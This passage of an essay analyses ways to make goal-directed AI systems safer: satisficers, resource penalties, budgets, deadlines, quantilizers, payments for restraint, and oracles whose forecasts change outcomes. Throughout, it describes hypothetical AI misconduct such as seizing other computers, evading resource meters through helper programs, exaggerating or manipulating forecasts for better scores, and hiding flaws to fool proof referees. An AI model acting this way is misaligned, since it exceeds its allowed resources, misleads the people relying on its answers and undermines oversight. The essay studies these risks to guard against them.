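This holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Instead of following a complicated strategy to reach its target, a satisficer can therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser choose the strategy. This plan is simpler if the satisficer can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.

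A commenter on the post gave an example in which rewriting is the only plan that works. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. She would take the 9 because it meets her target, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would take the 10, so it could expect 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin lands.

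Others replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite anything if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, including the decision to refuse the 9. But she then behaves just as a maximiser would. Another commenter asked why a satisficer that already expects to meet its target would change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser always meets the target if anything does, while staying a satisficer might not.

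This shows that becoming a maximiser is always an acceptable option. It doesn't show that the system will take it, because the rule doesn't specify how to choose between acceptable options, as several commenters noticed. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. That is sensible advice for a designer who hasn't specified how the system breaks ties, but it is a weak prediction. The worry is greatest for hard questions, where a system with a 95% target would spend most of its time below it and so have few acceptable options.

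Armstrong also tried requiring a satisficer to stay above its target after reaching it. Such an AI would then blind itself or switch itself off, because its expectation cannot fall if it receives no new information. A question-answering system that had to remain 95% confident in its proof would have a reason not to read the referee's report.

### Prices, and resources that escape them

Unlike a threshold, a price gives the system a reason to prefer small plans over large ones. The price also doesn't have to be very accurate, at least when the returns from computing shrink quickly. The table shows the search example at different prices.

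| Price per unit, as a share of the answer's value | Units bought | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 44 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 66 | 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 110 | 99.999% |

If the designers set the penalty for each unit of computing a thousand times too low, the system uses two and a half times as much computing. If they set it above 0.1, the system never starts, which is disappointing but harmless. Errors matter more when extra computing reduces the chance of failure more slowly. Suppose the chance of failure after c units is 1/c. The system then uses 32 units at a penalty of 0.001, and 1,000 units at a penalty of 0.000001.

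It is harder to penalize every resource the system might use. If the penalty covers only processor time on the company's account, the system incurs none for using a stolen computer or for talking a mathematician into checking the proof by hand. Penalizing one resource makes the others relatively more attractive, and some harmful methods, such as blackmail, need hardly any computing.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests limiting something more basic, such as how much matter an AI moves or how much energy it uses, and says that the total should "(somehow)" include all activity under the AI's control. Most of the difficulty is in counting all of that activity. Suppose the system writes a second program to find a proof, then switches itself off. A meter attached to the original system would show almost no use. A commenter on Armstrong's post considers this the main problem with satisficers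 too, because a simple way to reach a target is often to build a helper that gathers resources, and the helper may continue after the satisficer has what it needs.

To close this gap, the penalty would have to apply to every resource that anyone or anything uses because of the system's actions. The designers would then need to distinguish what the system caused from what would have happened anyway. This is fairly easy for a program on an isolated computer, but nobody could do it precisely for one that talks to thousands of people a day.

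Penalizing the system for the computing it uses does at least limit how much it checks its own usage. The system can never be certain how much computing it has used, but checking uses more, so beyond a certain point further checks aren't worth the added penalty.

### Budgets and deadlines

A budget caps the total computing a system can use instead of penalizing each unit. It is easier to set than a per-unit penalty, because nobody has to decide how much computing an answer is worth. Computing within the budget carries no penalty, so the system may use up its last unit for a trivial gain, but this does little harm if the budget is small.

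A cap removes the system's reason to seek more resources only if the cap is part of its goal. Suppose the goal is to output a proof, and the operators enforce a cap of 10 units by giving the system one computer for 10 days and no network connection. An 11th unit would still raise the system's chance of success, so it has a reason to get around the cap, and the operators are relying on these restrictions to stop it. If the goal is instead to output a proof using at most 10 units, using an 11th would make success impossible, so the system no longer has that reason to get around the cap.

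A milder form of Bostrom's problem remains under a budget, because the system can't be certain that it stayed within the budget and may keep recounting what it used. Recounting uses some of the budget, so it can't go on for long. But the system could recount with resources the budget doesn't count, and a penalty on resource use has the same gap.

If the goal has a deadline of noon on Friday and late answers don't count, nothing the system does that afternoon can help, however unsure it is about its proof. But a deadline makes extra hardware more useful beforehand, because the system can no longer leave one computer running until it succeeds.

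Whether the system tries to get more hardware depends on how long that takes. In the earlier example with a 10-day deadline, building a second computer took too long to be worthwhile. But if the system can rent one by the end of the first day, it gets 19 units of work instead of 10, and its chance of success rises from 65% to 86%. A deadline prevents expansion only if it is short compared with the time needed to get more hardware, and renting a server takes minutes.

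Unlike a deadline, a request for an answer "as soon as possible" can leave a system with reason to keep working after it answers. Suppose a correct proof loses 1% of its value each day. A system with a nearly certain proof should submit it at once, since another day's checking would lose far more value than it could add. But if a corrected version still counts, a correction tomorrow is worth 99% of what it would be worth today, so the system keeps checking after it submits the proof.

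Even with a fixed deadline, the system can't be certain that the deadline has passed. On Friday afternoon, it might still see a one-in-a-billion chance that its clock is fast and noon has not yet come. If further work carries no penalty, that chance is reason enough to continue, by the same reasoning as in the case of the hallucinated paperclips. A penalty of one millionth of the answer's value per unit of work would be enough to stop it. An operator could also stop it by cutting the power at noon, whatever the system believes about the time, provided that it hasn't started copies of itself elsewhere.

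### Choosing at random among good plans

To penalise or cap an AI's use of resources, designers have to know which resources to limit. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does not require a list of possible harms, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The rule starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. These probabilities can be based on how likely a person would be to take each action. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1%.

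Suppose the actions are plans a mathematician might follow, and one in a million involves taking over other people's computers. More computing raises the chance of a proof, so assume all these takeover plans rank in the top 1%. Choosing only from the top 1% makes each plan in it 100 times as likely as before, so the quantilizer picks a takeover plan with probability 100 × 0.000001, or one in 10,000. A maximiser would be certain to pick a takeover plan if it was the best plan available.

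The same calculation gives Taylor's general bound. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and this is never negative, then:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

The bound is 10 times the ordinary harm when q = 0.1 and 100 times when q = 0.01. Its main attraction is that it holds even for harms nobody thought of. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

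Quantilizing also addresses the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to reach a target, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do it if people rarely do.

Any guarantee of this kind depends on how safe the base distribution is. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. If ordinary behaviour already does serious harm that the utility function ignores, a cap of 100 times that harm is not reassuring.

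The factor of 1/q also limits the chance of success, which is a further problem for difficult questions. Suppose one in 10 million of the plans a mathematician might follow would lead to a proof of a famous conjecture. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a one in 100,000 chance of finding a proof. To make success likely, the designers would have to reduce q to about one in 10 million. But takeover plans are 10 times as common as successful plans in this example, so the bound would no longer rule out a takeover. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to questions a person could answer on a good day than to questions nobody has been able to answer. Starting from the plans of a stronger AI system could make proofs less rare, but someone would then have to show that takeovers were still rare among that system's plans.

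Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of being a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover over 10,000 independent choices is 63%. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, assuming that the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others. That assumption would fail if a series of harmless steps added up to a harmful plan.

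### Paying for restraint

How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on the website of Forethought, a research organisation. The reply is about Forethought's own proposal, in *Risk-Averse AIs*, to train AI systems that prefer a modest payment to a smaller chance of a successful rebellion. These systems would have diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further gain is worth less to them than the one before, and they could still maximise expected utility. Forethought is cautiously optimistic because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

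The one-question system already has diminishing returns from computing. With 10 units it has a 65% chance of finding a proof. Even if a successful takeover would give it unlimited computing and a certain proof, it would attempt one only if the chance of success were above 65%. If the operators promise it another 10 units for good behaviour, a small amount compared with what it could seize, its chance of finding a proof without a takeover rises to 88%, and a takeover would have to be at least that likely to succeed.

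Bostrom describes a similar scheme with reward tokens. The first token gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible utility, the next gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. If the AI thinks that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, it always cooperates.

Promising the AI a reward restrains it only if it expects to receive the reward. Bostrom points out that the AI might reasonably worry that its operators will change their minds, raise the standard or fail to notice that it has done what they asked. If it considers those risks greater than the risk of seizing the reward, the offer won't stop it from doing so. Once the one-question system has output its proof, the threat of switching it off no longer restrains it if a corrected version of the proof would still count, and the operators can offer it only more checking.

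## How an answerer can make its own answers come true

A forecast can help cause the event it describes. If a newspaper prints that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which could make the bank fail. An oracle that can only answer questions could affect the world in this way, and it might get a better score by doing so.

### The loop from forecast to outcome

Suppose somebody asks an oracle how likely an event is. Four things then happen:

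1. The oracle announces a probability.
2. People read it, believe it to some degree and change what they do.
3. Their actions make the event more or less likely.
4. The event happens or doesn't, and a scoring rule grades the announced probability against the result.

A reaction function g gives the probability g(p) that an event will happen once people have read the oracle's announced probability p. An announcement can't affect a solar eclipse, so g(p) is the same for every p. In a bank run, people withdraw their money when they expect others to, so g(p) rises with p. For a traffic jam, g(p) can fall as p rises, because drivers avoid a route when they hear that it will be jammed. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who copy the behaviour they expect from others "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits".

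A fixed point is an announced probability that is still correct after people have read it, so that g(p) = p. Forecasts of other quantities can also be fixed points. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, a company's profit is 4.2 plus 60% of the published forecast, so a forecast of 10.5 comes true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5).

### Whether a correct public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. People can react to a public forecast in ways that make it false, and they react to a corrected forecast too. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general.

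In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied public predictions of prices, and Herbert Simon studied those of elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They showed formally that a correct public prediction exists if the quantities involved are bounded and people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

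The proof for a single probability is short. If the oracle announces 0, the real chance is 0 or more. If it announces 1, the real chance is 1 or less. As the announced probability rises from 0 to 1, the real chance starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many variables.

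The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. Distancing always works, and cases always rise without it. No forecast is correct, because any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

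A forecaster also has to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can instead learn from the outcomes of its own earlier forecasts. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, meaning roughly that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

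Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose events always happen with the probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster that announces 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't indicate which events will happen. It could have been right every time by announcing only 0% or 100%.

### A founder asks about her startup

A question can also have several correct answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Heitzig uses this reaction function:

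g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36

The added term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so those are the fixed points. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, its answer will be correct. The 80% answer is unstable because small errors around it grow. Announcing 75% makes the real chance 74%, and announcing 85% makes it slightly more than 85%. Small errors around 10% and 90% shrink.

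Heitzig is less worried about the oracle's influence than about how it chooses between these answers. People consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. But the founder hasn't specified which of three futures to bring about, so any rule for picking one involves a choice, which a capable system could skew towards outcomes it prefers.

Heitzig's paper does not score the founder's forecasts. Adding the squared-error rule (the Brier score) gives the oracle a reason to choose none of the three. If it announces p, its expected penalty is g(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − g(p)) × p².

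| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The best-scoring announcements are 0% and 100%, and both are false. They have the same expected penalty, so an oracle that cares only about its score is indifferent between a 5% and a 95% chance that the company succeeds. Which announcement it makes could depend on something unrelated to the question, such as the order in which the program tries out answers.

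A different scoring rule can break the tie. The logarithmic rule penalises a forecaster by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecaster that announces 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs. With natural logarithms, the forecaster's best announcement about the startup is roughly 97.5%, which leads to a real chance of 94.4% and an expected penalty of 0.232. The best pessimistic announcement, about 2%, has an expected penalty of 0.255. The startup now probably survives, but only because the designers chose a different scoring rule.

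### Why exaggeration scores well

Boeken and colleagues split the expected squared-error penalty into two parts:

expected penalty = g(1 − g) + (g − p)²

Here g is the real chance of the event after the announcement. The term g(1 − g) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when g is 50% and zero when g is 0% or 100%. The term (g − p)² measures how far the announced chance, p, is from the real one.

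An ordinary forecaster does best by announcing the real chance, because it cannot change how unpredictable the event is. The founder's oracle, however, can reduce the unpredictability part from 0.09 to 0.0475 by announcing 0% instead of 10%, which adds only 0.0025 for inaccuracy.

How much an oracle gains by exaggerating depends on how strongly people react to its forecast. Suppose that, for the company with a 30% chance of going bankrupt, each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 30% is still correct, and it is the only fixed point. But the oracle gets its lowest expected penalty by announcing 23%, which makes the real chance 28.7%. The penalty is then 0.207, compared with 0.210 for announcing 30%. If each added point instead raises the real chance by two fifths of a point, the oracle minimizes its expected penalty by announcing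 0%, which makes the real chance 18%.

When the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies a simple equation:

p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − ½)

The slope g′(p) is how many points the real chance moves for each extra point in the forecast. If people follow the forecast, the slope is positive, and the oracle gains by giving an answer further from 50% than the real chance. If people do the opposite, the slope is negative, and the oracle gains by giving an answer closer to 50%.

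The equation also implies that exaggerating a forecast barely improves its score if the forecast has little effect on people's behaviour. With a slope of 0.02, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most one percentage point. But readers respond more to a forecaster they trust, so an oracle with a large audience and an excellent record would have more to gain from exaggerating than an obscure one.

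### Whether a better scoring rule would help

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues looked for scoring rules that reward fixed points. They considered strictly proper rules, under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events.

They proved that every such rule fails for some reaction functions, even when there is only one fixed point. Their proof starts from an imaginary world in which every announcement comes true. A strictly proper rule gives some announcements a higher expected score than others there, because some events are more predictable. If the world changes slightly, so that only one announcement comes true exactly, a more extreme announcement can still score better than that one.

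They also considered reaction functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. The probability is then zero that the best-scoring answer is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%. The equation for the squared-error rule shows why, since a best-scoring announcement in this range is exactly right only if the reaction function's slope there is zero or the announcement is 50%.

For a question with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy. If the designers know a limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the paper proves that any rule with this guarantee must give some errors vastly more weight than others. Suppose the real chance can move by as much as the forecast does, and the designers want errors below about one percentage point. Under the paper's formula,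 a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 then has to matter about 130,000 times as much as the same mistake near 1/2. An AI trained with this rule might never learn to forecast well near 1/2.

Even with one of these rules, the oracle favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the founder would hear a figure close to 10% or 90%, but never 80%.

The remedy fails when a question has three or more possible outcomes, such as whether the founder's company will go bankrupt, stay independent or be bought. No proper scoring rule can then guarantee an arbitrarily small error for every reaction function of a given strength. When people react only weakly, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the strength of their reactions.

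Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best announcement under the squared-error rule for 948 of them. The average distance between the announced and real probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138. Exaggeration is common in this simple model, but the random functions are not estimates of how strongly actual readers react.

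Boeken and colleagues propose to stop rewarding predictability altogether by subtracting an estimate of the event's unpredictability from the penalty, which leaves only (g − p)². The founder's oracle would then have an expected penalty of 0.0025 for announcing 0% and none for announcing 10%. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a single startup succeeds or fails only once. The method also gives 10%, 80% and 90% the same perfect score, so it leaves open the choice among them that worries Heitzig.

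*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another approach, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. A forecaster then gains only what its rivals lose, so it has no reason to make an event easier for all of them to predict.

### Picking, simplifying and steering

An oracle's answers can influence the world in at least three ways, which call for different safeguards.

An answerer can influence events by choosing among fixed points, which are answers that are correct once people have read them. Any fixed point it picks will be correct, so nobody could discover the influence by checking its accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A depositor who reads "90%" and sees a run has no evidence that "10%" would have been equally correct. Heitzig proposes removing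 the choice by having the answerer report a set of probabilities. Others propose grading answers as if nobody had read them.

An oracle can also make the world easier to predict. Under the squared-error rule and the bank's reaction function, the best reassuring forecast is about 3%, after which the chance of a run is 8% and the expected penalty is 0.078. If the oracle instead announces that a run is certain, the chance rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. The oracle would therefore help to ruin the bank, simply because its readers' reactions make a run more predictable than calm. Heitzig, citing work by Krueger and colleagues, suggests that a preference for predictable worlds could emerge as a hidden goal.

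The third way is to steer people towards easier questions. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster that predicts traffic on two roads. Jams on Route A are hard to predict. If the forecaster falsely announces a terrible jam there, everyone takes Route B, where its forecast is accurate, and nobody finds out whether the forecast for Route A was true.

They also give a numerical version, adapted from earlier work. A decision-maker chooses between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance, and takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 20% for the better action and 25% for the worse one, the decision-maker takes the worse one. The forecast for that action is correct and the expected penalty falls to 0.19, but the chance of success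 is half what it would have been.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each possible action. In the simpler case where the decision-maker always takes the action whose forecast they prefer, one solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the better action, but its goal is then about the world rather than the accuracy of its answer.

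An oracle that answers many questions could also influence what people ask. Suppose half the questions are about startups, with an average penalty of 0.2, and half are about eclipses, with no penalty. The overall average is 0.1. If the oracle's answers about startups are so dull that only a tenth of later questions are about startups, the average falls to 0.02. An oracle gains from this only if it cares about its average score on later questions. In the traffic example, the oracle doesn't need to care about later questions, because the false forecast for Route A improves the score of that same answer.

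An oracle can also make the questioner more predictable. If someone often asks it what they will do next and tends to follow its predictions, their behaviour becomes more regular. The oracle learns the pattern, and its next predictions become more accurate. By then it is hard to tell whether the predictions describe the person's habits or cause them.

### Whether the system has to intend any of this

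In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), several people argue about whether a powerful prediction machine will manipulate the world. An intern worries that the machine will have to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that training only adjusts the machine's outputs to look more like past observations, and that this is different from planning how to get the best score. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right.

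The startup example shows what the mathematician's kind of training could do. Suppose an oracle gives the same forecast to many similar startups, observes how many succeed, and announces that success rate as its forecast to the next group. If it begins with 40%, its forecasts fall to 31%, 23%, 17% and 14%, and continue towards 10%. If it begins with 85%, they rise towards 90%. The oracle never considers the effect of its forecasts, but its first forecast determines whether most of the later companies fail.

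This process does not always reach a fixed point. If people do exactly the opposite of what they hear, so that g(p) = 1 − p, an oracle that begins with 30% will alternate between 30% and 70% and never announce 50%, the correct answer.

An oracle trained in this way does not tend to exaggerate, because each training step moves its answer towards the real chance. Exaggeration can still arise without intent if the designers select systems by their scores. Suppose they test two versions of the founder's oracle on separate groups of startups. One version announces 10% and the other rounds 10% down to 0%. Their average penalties will be about 0.09 and 0.05, so the designers keep the version that rounds, even if neither version models how investors react.

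A system also doesn't have to recognise itself in its predictions for them to be self-fulfilling. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a system that revises its story of the future until the story seems plausible. The system may know of a forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true, without knowing that it is that forecaster. If its story includes this forecaster predicting an event, the event seems more plausible, so the system is more likely to predict it.

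Training might even reward making the world less predictable. The economist in Demski's story compares the machine's training to a prediction market, where traders make money by being right when others are wrong. A trader who can secretly cause a surprising event can bet on it first. If the parts of a system compete for influence in a similar way, they could gain from events that their rivals fail to foresee. A forecaster's incentives therefore depend on whether it is rewarded for reducing its own penalty or for beating others.

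Forecasts can therefore be self-fulfilling without intent, but intent would probably make them more dangerous. A system that drifts towards 10% can only follow the reactions it meets in training, but one that understands its readers and plans for a better score could also choose its wording, its timing and what to leave out, even for a question it had never seen.

### Mathematical questions and the judges of proofs

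No announcement affects whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof of November 2026 shows that it is true, so its reaction function is g(p) = 1 for every p. The only fixed point is 1, and the squared-error penalty for announcing p, (1 − p)², is also smallest at p = 1. If the hypothesis had been false, the only fixed point would have been 0, with a penalty of p². Heitzig proves more generally that if the answer doesn't affect the outcome, there is exactly one probability that the oracle should report. The oracle therefore has no self-fulfilling answers to choose between, and it cannot make the truth more predictable.

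But if the system has to supply a proof, somebody or something must judge it, and the system's output can affect the judge. Suppose the system can either keep looking for a valid proof, with a 10% chance of finding one, or write a flawed argument that a human referee has a 30% chance of accepting. If the score depends on the referee's verdict, the flawed argument has three times the expected score. The system might hide the flaw in a long calculation or in a step it calls obvious. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that someone can judge the truth objectively, so their theorems do not cover this case.

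A system whose only goal is to output a valid proof gains nothing from fooling the referee, because a flawed proof is still a failure even if everyone accepts it. The danger comes from a goal of scoring well, which the system could achieve by fooling the referee. A proof checker such as Lean is a better judge than a tired referee because confident prose has no effect on it, but the system could still look for a bug in the checker.

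The system could also steer the questioner towards an easier problem. It might persuade a mathematician that checking the first trillion zeros of the zeta function is good enough, or present a proof of a weaker statement that resembles the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician can guard against a substituted statement by specifying the exact formal statement before the system starts work and accepting only a proof of that statement.

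## Whether wanting to know is safer than wanting to change the world

An oracle that exaggerates its forecasts to get a better score is still, in a sense, only trying to be accurate. Philosophers have studied cases like this, mostly without machines in mind, to understand how believing differs from wanting and how a person who cared only about having true beliefs would behave.

### Which side has to change

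Philosophers use the phrase "direction of fit" for a difference between beliefs and desires. A belief should match the world, so one that doesn't is mistaken. A desire isn't mistaken when the world doesn't match it, and the person who has it tries to change the world.

*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) explains this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose butter is on the list but the man buys margarine. His mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote down "butter", the mistake is in her notes, and she should correct them.

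Some philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their causal roles. According to Michael Smith, a belief that there is butter in the basket tends to disappear when the person sees that there isn't, while a desire for butter tends to last and to move the person to get some. Konek and Levinstein focus instead on what makes actions and beliefs good. In their view, an action is good to the extent that it brings about what the agent wants, while a belief is good to the extent that it is accurate and gets no credit for making itself accurate. If God believes there is light when there is none, the belief has no merit as a belief, even if it then causes light. Once there is light, the belief is valuable because it is true, not because it produced the light.

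An epistemic goal involves both directions of fit. The belief or answer the agent wants should fit the world, but wanting it is a desire, and like any desire it can lead to action. Usually the agent only has to change its own mind. But suppose a detective is paid according to how well her notes match what is in a man's shopping basket, and she has written "butter" when the basket contains margarine. She could swap the margarine for butter while he isn't looking. If she only wants a match, she has no reason to prefer correcting her notes.

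### What settling a question requires

*The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (Friedman, 2020) describes how wanting to know something places demands on what a person does. Zetetic norms, from the Greek for seeking, are norms for conducting an inquiry. Friedman's zetetic instrumental principle is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to do so.

In Friedman's main example, someone who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. During that hour, the counter could learn many other things, such as what the passers-by are doing or what time it is in Shanghai. Thinking about these things would make the counter lose count, so under the zetetic principle the counter ought to ignore them. But a standard norm in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief,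 always permits people to believe what they have excellent evidence for. The same belief about a passer-by then seems to be both permitted and forbidden. Friedman counts the zetetic principle as an epistemic norm, and concludes that epistemology as philosophers now practise it has trouble accommodating inquiry.

The principle is about what an inquirer ought to do, so it doesn't predict what any person or machine will do. But it shows that a purely intellectual goal can require travel, time and a place to stand. Friedman only briefly discusses the details that determine how far such requirements go.

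Friedman leans towards the principle that people should take the best means to their ends, but uses a weaker one, that they should take the necessary means, because the argument needs nothing more. The choice makes little difference to someone counting windows, but a lot to a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis. Dismantling a planet to build computers was not a necessary means of proving the hypothesis, since Alpöge proved it without doing so in November 2026, with Claude's help, as Mint reported. It could still be part of the best means if each extra computer raises the chance of success.

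Philosophers also disagree about whether a person with a goal must take the means to it, or must only choose between taking the means and giving up the goal. Someone who wants to know how many windows a building has, and learns that an accurate count would require stealing the building's plans, can decide that the number isn't that important. An agent with only one final goal has nothing else that could make the goal worth giving up.

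Friedman adds that the principle doesn't settle what to do. If the window factory calls to report a welding accident, perhaps the person counting should leave. A person would leave because they care about the people at the factory. A system that cared only about the count wouldn't have that reason. It would also have a reason not to answer the phone, since the call could make it lose its place, so it might never find out about the accident.

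### Judging beliefs and judging inquiries

Thorstad replies to Friedman in *Inquiry and the epistemic* that norms for belief and norms for inquiry apply to different things. Suppose Holmes is interviewing a witness to a murder and notices a bird flying strangely outside. If he watches the bird, he conducts his inquiry badly, but his resulting beliefs about it may be rational. These judgements are compatible because the first is about how he used his attention and the second is about his beliefs.

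Conversely, a rational strategy for answering questions can involve an irrational belief. Thorstad imagines the head of a research laboratory who is abusive to her employees. If she realised that they dislike her, she would become much less productive and leave many research questions unanswered, so she ignores the evidence. Ignoring it may be a rational strategy for answering research questions, but her belief that her employees love her is irrational.

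Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, goes further and argues that only ordinary, all-things-considered norms of action govern inquiry. Part of the argument builds on work by Thomas Kelly. A person can't believe that God exists on the basis of wanting to go to heaven, but that wish can be a reason to look for evidence. Similarly, people check the weather because they are planning a picnic. Inquiry is an activity like any other, so the resources it takes and its consequences count for or against it.

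Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, also considers the norms of inquiry practical. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* defends the opposite view. It argues that the norms for gathering more evidence are not significantly different from those for responding to evidence one already has, and that people criticise each other on epistemic grounds for gathering evidence poorly.

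Safety depends on whether the agent gives any weight to the bad effects of its inquiry, and little on whether the norms are called epistemic or practical. If Thorstad is right, those effects include harm to other people, and an agent that considers only how well its own inquiry is going will get the answer to "Should I do this?" wrong. Some of the harm may be to other inquiries. Daniel Friedman (not Jane Friedman) argues in *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* that inquirers have a right against interference. An oracle that took over a university's computers to work on its own question would seem to violate that right, but the theft would not count against its success in answering the question.

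### Buying accuracy with a false belief

Many philosophers hold that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good, and that the rules of rational belief are justified because following them is a good way to be accurate. Hilary Greaves challenged this view in 2013 with several cases, which Konek and Levinstein analyse.

In the best-known case, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. Each therefore has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that there is a child in front of her, and all ten will come out if she is certain that there isn't.

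Emily also sets her degree of belief about each of the ten children to that child's chance of coming out. The table shows her total expected penalties under the squared-error rule.

| Belief that the child is there | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Penalty for the visible child | Expected penalty for the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
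| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, the total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. Emily therefore gets the most accurate beliefs overall by denying that there is a child in front of her. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Most people would consider it irrational to accept the bribe, but accepting it seems to follow from a simple instruction to be as accurate as possible.

The result depends on how many children are in the summerhouse. If there were three, Emily's penalty would be 0.75 for believing what she sees and 1 for denying it. With four, it would be 1 whatever she believed about the visible child. Konek and Levinstein point out that the penalties also depend on the measure of accuracy, but that for any reasonable measure, denying what she sees would lower her penalty in some version of the case.

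In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. If his confidence is x, his expected penalty for inaccuracy is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if he is 50% confident and zero if he is certain either way. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would be just as happy to be certain of falling as to be certain of getting across. His death would not count against being certain of falling, because the penalty measures only how far his belief is from the truth.

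### Holding the world fixed

Konek and Levinstein answer that Greaves's puzzles mix up the state of having a belief with the act of coming to have it. They hold that an act should be judged by what it causes, but a state of belief by how well it fits the world as it is, with no credit for having changed the world.

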